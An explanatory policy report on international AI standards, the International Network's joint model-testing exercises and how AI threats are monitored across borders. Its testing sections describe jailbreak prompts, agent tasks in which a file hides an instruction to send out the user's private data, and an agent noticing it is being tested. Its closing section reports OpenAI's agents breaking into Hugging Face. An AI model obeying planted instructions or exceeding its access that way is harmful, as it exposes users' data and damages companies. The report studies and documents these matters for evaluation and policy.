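Governments that want a veto on policy questions will therefore prefer the ITU, and companies that want their own vote will prefer the IEEE. At ISO and IEC, a company has to work through its national body, and a government needs allies to block a text. Because these organizations cover overlapping subjects, a proposer with a weak case in one can try another.

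### How a voluntary text gains force

The simplest way to give ISO/IEC 42001 force is a purchasing contract that requires certification to it. The certificate means little unless the auditors are competent. ISO and IEC published requirements for auditors in 2025, as ISO/IEC 42006.

Governments are also large buyers. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement binds only the members that have signed it. It requires them to base the technical specifications in their tenders on international standards where these exist. A ministry can thus spread a standard by buying products that meet it, without new legislation.

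A country can adopt an international standard without requiring companies to follow it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001 : 2023* (2024) is identical to the international text. CEN and CENELEC have adopted 42001 as a European standard, and the Slovenian standards institute, SIST (2026), published its version in May 2026. Adoption gives the text a national number and makes it easier to cite in laws and tenders, but the standard remains voluntary for companies in India and Slovenia.

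**Trade law** puts pressure on legislators to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation must use the relevant international standards as a basis, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. In 2002, Peru used this rule to win a case that required the EU to change its regulation on sardines. The regulation had reserved the name "sardines" for a single species of fish, although an international food standard let sellers use the name for others with a qualifying word, such as the country of origin.

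A government that writes an AI law could in principle face the same kind of complaint, but it would have several possible defences. The agreement covers products, and lawyers can dispute whether a model that customers reach over the internet is a product or a service. The government can also argue that the standard does not serve the law's aim. The standard must also come from a body that counts as international under WTO rules. The *Directives* list the six principles that the WTO's committee on technical barriers uses to judge this, including openness. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's appeal judges held that a labelling scheme did not qualify because countries could join the agreement behind it only by invitation. A standard from an invitation-only group of AI testing institutes might fail for the same reason.

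**The EU's presumption of conformity** gives a standard more force than the other routes do. A company that follows a harmonised standard cited by the EU is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Officials assess the standard against the law before the EU cites it, as the European Commission explained in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. A company may choose another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough, which few small firms will want to attempt.

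The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 in this way for Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, to have a quality management system. It found the standard unsuitable because the two texts differ fundamentally in how they define risk and in what a management system is for. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means uncertainty about the organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

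Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects one good applicant in a thousand. The lender may consider this error rate negligible, even though a rejected applicant may lose a home. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess how their AI affects individuals and society, but under a management system that serves the organisation's aims, the lender can still treat the applicant's loss as tolerable. The EU wanted a system that starts from the harm to the applicant.

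The episode also shows that a win in an international committee has limited value. An AI standard can gain the most legal force in Europe, but the leading international AI standard did not gain it there, so the Europeans had to write their own.

### Europe's late standards

The European standards committee, JTC 21, started early enough. It already existed when the Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. A Council of the EU timeline gives April 2025 as the deadline.

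That month, the two bodies admitted that they were behind and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, Euronews). The Commission issued a new request with a deadline of August 2026, the month when most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin. Even if the bodies had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to read the standards before they needed them.

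The drafts were part of the trouble. About a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the requirements, the scope of each standard, and how the standards fitted together. The drafters' task was also unusual. A harmonised standard normally describes a product, such as a lift or a toy, but these standards also had to turn legal duties about bias and human oversight into requirements that an auditor can check.

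In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC resorted to emergency measures, which they announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, supporters thought the plan balanced urgency with openness, since the public could still comment at the end, while critics, including some of the drafters, thought that involving fewer people and skipping steps would undermine the consensus that gives a standard its authority.

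The first result was EN 18286, a quality management standard that fills the role for which the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduced it with the sentence "This standard changes everything." According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. That was almost 41 months after the first request.

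Most of the set was still unpublished at that point. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards service, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development as of July 2026. The main published ones include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists. The texts on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and training data were still drafts. A provider that follows EN 18286 therefore gets the presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the AI system itself.

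By then the EU had changed the law accordingly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the AI Act, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of them would have applied. For stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

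The preamble to the regulation attributes the delay both to late standards and to member states' slowness in appointing enforcement authorities, so the original dates might have slipped even if the standards had been on time. Even so, the delay shows a weakness in the European model. Lawmakers left the technical detail to private bodies that they cannot command, and when those bodies were late, the law's protections were postponed by sixteen months. Companies that do not want the new duties also have some reason to let the drafting drag on, although the difficulty of the task is enough to explain most of the delay.

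As a fallback, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which would carry the same presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and preferred to issue guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

The AI standards with the most legal force apply to high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, because those are what the Commission's request covers. They do not directly apply to the advanced models that might help someone build a weapon. Providers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

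### Who takes part

China has made standards a national project. On 24 November 2026, its market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 on general matters, such as data governance and security, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. China also has nearly 400 experts registered in the AI work of ISO and IEC, according to Wang and Cao's report for state television, *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (2026). SC 42 accounts for 155 registrations, across all of its working groups.

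The Chinese term for the 155 refers to registrations, so one person in three working groups may be counted three times. The 78 include projects still under way, and many of the sectoral ones belong to committees outside SC 42. In July 2026, SC 42 had 44 published standards and 48 in development. The announcement does not break down the 29 general standards by committee, but if all of them were in SC 42, China would have led almost a third of the committee's total.

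The United States is strongest in leadership positions. An American has chaired SC 42 since its founding, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. The secretariat manages the projects and decides with the chair how to proceed after each round of comments. Because the chair and other leaders judge whether there is consensus, these positions may give the United States more influence than a large number of projects would.

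Europe's strength in ISO is its number of votes. The EU itself has no seat, but each of its 27 member states has a national body. China has hundreds of experts but only one vote, the same as Luxembourg, which has a population of under 700,000 and 28 delegates on its national AI committee. If 40 countries vote on a draft, 11 votes against it are enough to block it. The EU countries could do that by themselves if they agreed, whereas China or the United States would need ten allies.

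Expert numbers for Europe are harder to compare with China's. The Commission has no official statistics on how many people in JTC 21 work for companies, governments or charities. Commission officials can see on the committee's online platform which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

Low-income countries can vote, but they have trouble taking part in drafting. A project needs experts from only five countries, so a text can go from proposal to publication without an author from a poor country. Meetings run for years, and somebody has to pay the experts' salaries. The EU gives the consumer group ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000. Even with this funding, a Commission evaluation found that such groups' main difficulties included the length and cost of the process. A standards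 agency in a poor country, with a few staff covering everything from cement to software, is likely to be worse off. ISO has a "twinning" scheme that pairs such agencies with experienced ones. This may help individual countries learn the procedure, but it does not pay for years of drafting.

Under the rules, leading a project may give a country influence, because the country can choose the subject and supply the first draft, to which everyone else then reacts. But the project leader has to act without regard to nationality, other countries' experts sit in the working group, and two thirds of the participating members must approve the result.

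China's best example is ISO/IEC 5259-4, a 2024 standard on data quality. Fan Kefeng, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said that EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules (Fu, 2026, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*). Fan is an interested party, and a technical reference does not have the force of law. JTC 21 is writing its own standard on the quality and governance of datasets, which is the one meant to support the AI Act. China's project count is therefore good evidence of effort and some power over the agenda, but weak evidence that Chinese preferences end up in foreign rules.

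### Objections to standards bodies

Many critics think **companies dominate the drafting**. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large firms had too much influence in JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The committee's minutes are closed to the public, and its code of conduct forbids participants from revealing other attendees' identities or employers without consent.

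The Commission replied that the work needs people who know the industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC's experts contributed to that standard from the start.

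The questionnaire is not very reassuring, because a head count does not show who writes the text or who can afford to attend every meeting, and "independents" could include the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know. The campaigners cannot easily prove their case either while the affiliations remain secret. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them. She also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. That seems the right remedy, since publishing affiliations would take little effort and would let outsiders check both sides' claims.

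Another complaint is that committees **settle value judgements as if they were technical questions**. Suppose a hiring tool assesses two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified people in group A and 20 in group B. A tool that picks exactly the qualified people treats every individual correctly, but it selects 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To equalise those rates, it would have to reject qualified people from group A or accept unqualified people from group B. No statistical method can determine which outcome is fairer. Yet JTC 21's draft on bias is meant to contain "concepts, measures and requirements", and choosing a measure means favouring one idea of fairness over another.

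SC 42 acknowledges that it deals with societal concerns. It resolved to add them to its programme at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, according to its *SC42 Business Plan 2022* (2023). Defenders of the European system point to its political checks. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard once the Commission has cited it.

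These checks catch a standard that contradicts the law, but they are less useful on questions the law doesn't address. The Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that fits the legal requirements. Drafters could avoid choosing a measure of bias by making developers report several and leaving the decision to a regulator or a court. But the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, which pushes drafters to decide. If lawmakers want to make such decisions themselves, they have to write them into the law.

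Perhaps the most common criticism is that **standards arrive years after the technology**. On 29 October 2024, almost two years after the release of ChatGPT, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 circulated its *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) for guidance on the risks of generative AI. Chinese officials call it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. The guidance was still in development in July 2026, by which time AI companies had replaced their leading models several times.

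Some of this slowness does little harm. A definition of "training data", or a rule that somebody senior must sign off on risks, does not go out of date with each new model, and NIST has warned against standardising before the science is ready. ISO and IEC also have a faster product, the publicly available specification, which needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot. A committee can use it to adopt a document that another organisation has already published. Even that may be too slow for matters that change every few months, such as ways to get past a model's safeguards, and a full international standard is unsuitable for them. The *Directives* allow committees to cancel or convert a project if it would be finished after the market had chosen something else.

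The main objection for advanced models is that **process standards do not measure how dangerous a model is**. A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a model that gives good advice on making nerve agents, as long as it followed its procedures for assessing and approving the release. EN 18286 also concerns how a company works.

Aviation and medicine also rely on process standards, because good procedures catch faults that no final inspection would find. Required procedures also leave records that investigators can use after an accident to see who knew what. These are good reasons to have process standards, but they don't justify having little else. Aircraft makers follow procedures and also have to show that the wing will bear a given load, and AI mostly lacks an equivalent test. SC 42 is working on a series about testing AI, a broader successor to its method for measuring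 classification performance, and a common set of data elements for reporting incidents. Most of the practical guidance on testing for the dangers of advanced models comes from outside SC 42, chiefly from government bodies such as NIST and the AI safety institutes in the Network.

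## How far have governments agreed on how to test advanced AI models?

The ten members of the Network have agreed on how an evaluator should plan, run and report an automated test of an AI model, but not on which tests to run, what settings to use, or what result would show that a model is too dangerous to release. In the Network's first joint exercise, three government teams gave the same model the same reading test and got scores up to nine points apart. Much of the Network's work since then has focused on finding out why such gaps arise.

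### From "safety" to "measurement"

The Network began at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and its membership has not changed since. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that members signed a mission statement and discussed the results of a first joint test, and that more than $11 million went to research on AI-generated content. The Korea AI Safety Institute lists the Network's three original areas of work as the risks of synthetic content, the testing of AI systems, and risk assessment for advanced systems.

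Over the next year, the US administration changed, and the Network had no agreed chair from the Paris summit in February 2025 until July. The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one, part of NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the Network also dropped "safety" from its name.

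Supporters presented the change as sharpening the Network's focus. The UK government said the new name reflected the Network's evolving priorities and would help measurement keep pace with the technology. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the Network's mission was to build trust, which the government considers vital to AI adoption. The American reasons focused more on national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists CAISI's aims in the Network as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

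MLex reported the Network's change of name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. One objection to the new name is that a body devoted to measurement could report what a model can do without asking whether it is safe. The Network's later guidance partly supports this concern, because it leaves out tests of safeguards. However, the joint exercises were about method from the start, so the new name describes them better than the old one did.

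| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, a multilingual benchmark | 14 in the multilingual benchmark | 9.4 points between two institutes |
| Second, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests; hacking exercises (Mistral Large only) | Ten | Automated judge and humans differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese |
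| Third, July 2025 | Two unnamed agents for fraud and data leaks, two unnamed open models for hacking | Multi-step tasks with software tools | Nine, for fraud and data leaks | Automated judge and humans differed on up to 41% of tasks in one language |

### Three institutes, one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from the American company Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes chose widely used benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, because they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model.

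Singapore first measured the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 89.9%, while the United Kingdom measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had used the same examples. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different parsers, the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text. After the corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

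If a model solves a problem correctly but reaches the length limit before writing its final answer, the parser finds no answer and marks the problem wrong. The corrections raised Singapore's score by about 6.3 percentage points, although the model had not changed.

The GSM8K gap was mostly a mistake, but a second gap, on SQuAD2.0, was deliberate. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the passage does not answer, to catch models that make things up. Each institute wrote its own prompt to see how much the wording mattered.

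| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed, tuned for this benchmark | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of words in the model's answer that are correct) with recall (the share of words in the correct answer that the model's answer includes). It equals 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). If the correct answer is "Gibraltar" and the model writes "It was Gibraltar", precision is one third, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5. Instructing the model to reply as briefly as possible could double that score without improving the model's reading.

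None of the three scores is wrong. The American score is probably closest to the best the model can do, and the British score is probably closest to what someone gets by simply asking. The British and American scores differ by 9.4 points, even though the margins of error are under half a point, because those margins cover only chance variation within one method and not the effect of changing methods. The figures also don't show whether the reasoning or the instructions helped more, since the American team changed both.

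The American institute also ran a benchmark in 14 languages on its own. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had supplied worked examples only in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Who grades the answers?

The second exercise, published in February 2025, tested how models reply to harmful requests. People can disagree about whether such a reply is safe, whereas a maths problem has one right answer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means talking a model out of its safeguards. Institutes translated all or part of the set into nine languages besides English, and Singapore ran the two models in every language. A third language model then graded each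 answer as acceptable or not, and speakers of each language also graded the answers.

Human graders judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English. Both models' results were weakest on jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages.

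The automated judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

In Japan's figures, the judge made both models look safer than people's ratings did. Of 400 answers that one model gave to the Japanese prompts, people rejected 81. The judge rejected only 41, all of which people had also rejected. The model's share of acceptable answers was therefore 79.8% according to people and 89.8% according to the judge. For the other model, people rejected 30 answers and the judge 11, which gives 92.5% and 97.3%. A regulator who relied on the judge alone would have underestimated the danger of both models and seen a gap of 7.5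 points between them instead of about 13.

Translation also changed the test. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy", which sounds harmless. Canada's team, which graded the Cantonese answers, noted that a prompt about pirating T. S. Eliot's poetry did not describe an offence in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Still, when an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different grades, the answers themselves differed in over 80% of cases, so differences between graders explain only a minority of the mismatches.

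In the cybersecurity part of the second exercise, the UK institute ran Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks. This time the members agreed on all the prompts before testing began. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this made review faster and comparisons more robust than in the pilot, which is the most direct evidence from the exercises that a shared protocol helps.

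### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools and take several steps to reach a goal. Its results came out in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that, for the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, an innocent request led the agent to a file with a hidden instruction to send out the user's private data. A third group was innocent but risky, such as publishing a list of posts, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so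 no real data could leak.

An agent passed a malicious task only by refusing it outright, and failed an innocent task if it refused. On average, one agent passed about 46% of tasks and the other about 23%. Both automated judges disagreed with people more often than the single judge in the second exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In one task, the judges classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign.

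Even an accurate pass rate can mislead. Canada's team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that this was because they followed Farsi instructions less well, and predicted that they would become less safe as their Farsi improved. France's team concluded that an overall pass rate is very hard to interpret and that each kind of task needs its own rate. The report's chapters also give different English pass rates for the stronger agent, 57.1% in Canada's and 60% in France's, perhaps because they differed in how they treated tasks that graders could not assess.

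For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australian and EU teams ran two open models, called E and F, on two benchmarks of hacking exercises. They started from a common set-up and then changed one setting at a time. One of these was temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. On the easier benchmark, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score by about 39%, while Model F's barely changed. (The report's closing summary mistakenly swaps the two models.)

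The likely reason is that Model F had two further settings that ruled out improbable words, and Model E did not. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and yet run different tests. A finding about one model also may not apply to another. South Korea varied the temperature for one of the agents in the fraud and data-leak tasks and found no significant effect.

Tools had a less visible effect. When the teams took away the tool for running Python programs, both models usually found another way to run them, and success fell only slightly. But on the easier benchmark, total use of tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes, rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A laboratory with a tight token limit might have recorded many more failures.

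Some failures were the testers' fault. In one task, they told the model to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which spoiled four attempts out of ten. Another task required a download that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. Keyword searches found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

The statistical analysis of the cybersecurity tests found that the choice of benchmark made the most difference and that most settings made little. Testers therefore don't always need to use identical settings, but they need to record all of them because nobody knows beforehand which will matter for a new model.

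### The principles of February 2026

After the San Diego meeting, the members turned these lessons into a list of principles. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, sets out eight:

- Decide what the evaluation is for before developing or running it.
- Report methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work.
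- Match the settings to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- Make results robust, with estimates of uncertainty and realistic conditions.
- Take different languages and cultures into account.

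These are sensible, but they do not ensure that institutes report the same score. The three institutes in the pilot could have followed all eight and still published 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 for the same model, though readers would at least have known why the scores differed.

The members left five questions open. They had not decided whether every evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. They also had not agreed on what to test first when money is short, what to publish or withhold, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it.

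Three members have since published their own answers, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. France advises evaluators with little money to start from the decision the results will inform, and to run light tests before expensive ones. Singapore recommends testing systems in realistic environments and combining fixed rules, automated judges and people. Canada favours publishing methods but not the most dangerous data.

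### The best-practice document and NIST AI 800-2

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The document is intended for third-party evaluators, who do not work for the model's developer. It covers existing automated tests, mostly those that measure what a model can do.

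The document builds on NIST AI 800-2, American guidance on automated benchmark tests, which NIST had released as a draft for public comment by February 2026. The Network adopted three design principles from the draft: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should be controlled. For the details of most steps, the document refers readers to the NIST text. It mainly adds advice for outside testers on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. The United States has thus supplied much of the technical basis for the Network's guidance, even though it did not take part in the third exercise.

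To keep results comparable, the Network says evaluators should always grade answers by the same criteria. They can use different prompts and settings for different models if the aim is to find out the most that each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide another's abilities. By this reasoning, the American team could legitimately tune its SQuAD2.0 prompt to measure the model's best performance. But the document does not specify how much effort each model should get, so a laboratory that spends a month tuning prompts for one model and a day for another will still produce an unfair comparison.

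To keep tuning from inflating the result, evaluators should split the questions into separate sets. They explore with two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the total and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. This makes the final score less precise, especially for a small benchmark. Keeping a quarter of the 156 fraud and leak tasks for the final score would leave 39, each worth 2.6 percentage points. For a model that passes half the time, the 95% margin of error would be about 16 points either way, instead of about 8 with all 156. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and accepts that the number of questions in each set matters more.

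The rest of the advice addresses problems found in the joint exercises. It recommends that evaluators compare automated judges with human graders on a sample, run each question several times and start with small trials to find bugs. It also recommends keeping full logs, including the model version, the company hosting it and all the settings, and reporting any sign that a model has recognised the test as a test. This happened in the third exercise, where one agent created a false identity as asked and added a reminder to use "such simulations responsibly".

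### What the agreement does not cover

The guidance is voluntary and does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, or the interpretation of results. Two laboratories could therefore follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The guidance may gain some indirect force in Europe, where the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, but the code does not require anyone to use the Network's methods.

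China is not a member of the Network, so the Network's methods do not bind Chinese testers, even informally, and any exchange with them has to happen outside it. In the second exercise, Australia graded the Mandarin answers and Canada the Cantonese ones. Outsiders can grade such answers competently, but they are less able to judge what would count as harmful in China.

**A government that wants to test a closed model before its release needs the developer's cooperation or a law that requires access.** The Network largely avoided this problem by testing models whose weights anyone can download. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, noted that the American and British institutes had jointly tested a model from Anthropic, but that the United Kingdom seemed to be moving away from making such testing compulsory.

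Members' resources differ, and so do their roles. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the published reports and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, but found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so money cannot be the whole explanation, and the reports do not show whether either country wanted a larger role. But if an institute has only graded answers from models that someone else ran, its agreement with the result is not an independent check.

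AI agents are developing faster than the methods for testing them. The third joint exercise in 2025 tested agents, but the July 2026 guidance excludes them, and the Network has made them its next topic. Some of the earlier findings may be out of date. In 2025, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped the models in the hacking tasks, but the guidance cites later British work in which higher limits raised success rates on cyber tasks. The joint exercises also seem to have stopped, as Adan and colleagues found none after July 2025.

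### Does comparability have to come first?

Governments have good reason to agree on how to measure models before writing binding rules. Suppose a law banned the release of any model that scored 80 or more on a test of a dangerous skill. If the laboratories' results differed as much as they did on SQuAD2.0, the same model would be illegal according to the American institute and legal according to the British and Singaporean ones. Developers would look for the laboratory whose method gave their model the lowest score, and courts would have trouble enforcing the limit.

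This argument applies to rules that depend on a score, and even those do not require ten governments to agree. A law can name one protocol and one laboratory, as long as other countries do not have to accept the result. But a fixed protocol may suit some models better than others, and developers can train a model to do well on it.

Waiting for comparable scores also has drawbacks. The Network needed 20 months to produce guidance on the simplest kind of automated test, and comparable tests of agents may take longer. Rules that do not depend on scores could come sooner. Governments could already require developers to give testers access before release, or to keep tamper-resistant test records, the AI counterpart of the oil tankers' separate ballast tanks. Such records would also make results easier to compare later, since the three institutes in the pilot found the cause of their maths discrepancy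 by sharing code and logs.

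## Who watches for AI threats across borders, and what can they see?

Expert panels read published research, the OECD reads the news, the European Commission receives legally required reports, and companies and computer emergency teams warn each other privately. All of them depend on somebody else to reveal a danger. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, Hugging Face noticed the attack before any of these bodies did.

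### Expert panels

Two international groups of experts summarise AI research for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026 and focuses on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to manage them. The other, the UN's scientific panel, has a wider remit that includes farming, schooling and neglected languages. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads the first group and co-chairs the second with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its main points, so a minister should not treat agreement between the two groups as fully independent confirmation.

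The UN panel's main strength is its membership. Its 40 members took their seats in February 2026 and come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel. The Network, by contrast, has no Chinese member. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). A government will find it harder to dismiss a warning as a rival's propaganda if one of its own scientists helped to write it.

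Findings that 40 people agree on tend to be cautious. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The members wrote it in about a month and a half, using figures through May, according to the United Nations transcript.

The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they can either decide now on thin evidence or wait for better evidence and perhaps act too late. One of the panel's own figures shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. At that pace, about 2.3 percentage points a month, a year-old score would be about 28 points too low. The panel plans short briefs on pressing subjects, and the General Assembly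 can hear from it up to twice a year, but the first full report is not due until 2027.

The panel also found more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, and concluded that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. Some come with no means of measurement, and others measure only inputs. For instance, a government could count the incident reports it receives each year without finding out whether they prevented any harm. The panel has listed the effectiveness of these instruments as a possible subject for a brief.

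The General Assembly resolution that created the panel, 79/325, limits it to non-military matters. The panel can assess how AI might help a criminal gang make a biological weapon, but not how it might help an army do so. The panel also makes no recommendations. When a reporter asked why it had not proposed an international body to examine models before release, the co-chairs replied that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the panel's ability to provide evidence. That seems reasonable for a panel whose members come from rival states. The panel's reliance on published evidence is a more serious limit, because companies do not have to publish what they see in their own laboratories.

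### News reports

The OECD's incident monitor is faster because it uses news reports instead of research. The earliest known entry on the Hugging Face break-in, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), illustrates the steps:

1. Once the news service Event Registry has grouped the articles about an event, a language model classifies the event. It labelled the break-in an incident because an AI agent had harmed a company's property and gained access to its data.
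2. AI writes a short summary and the reasons for the decision.
3. The system adds labels for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the AI system's task. The labels on this entry include IT infrastructure, businesses, and economic and reputational harm.
4. The OECD publishes the entry with the related articles and a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

This entry appeared on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and on the same day as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Because the disclosure was a company blog post rather than a news report, the monitor probably had little material to use until journalists covered the story.

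Four days is quick compared with an annual report, but the monitor is less reliable for counting incidents. By 6 August it had at least seven separate entries on the break-in, and at least three more that combined it with other events or covered its aftermath. One of the seven, OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026), dates the hack to 22 July, nine days after it ended. An official who counted each entry as an incident would count this break-in at least seven times. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection with human editors, has a single record of the case, *Incident 1604*, which links 12 reports and gives a dated timeline.

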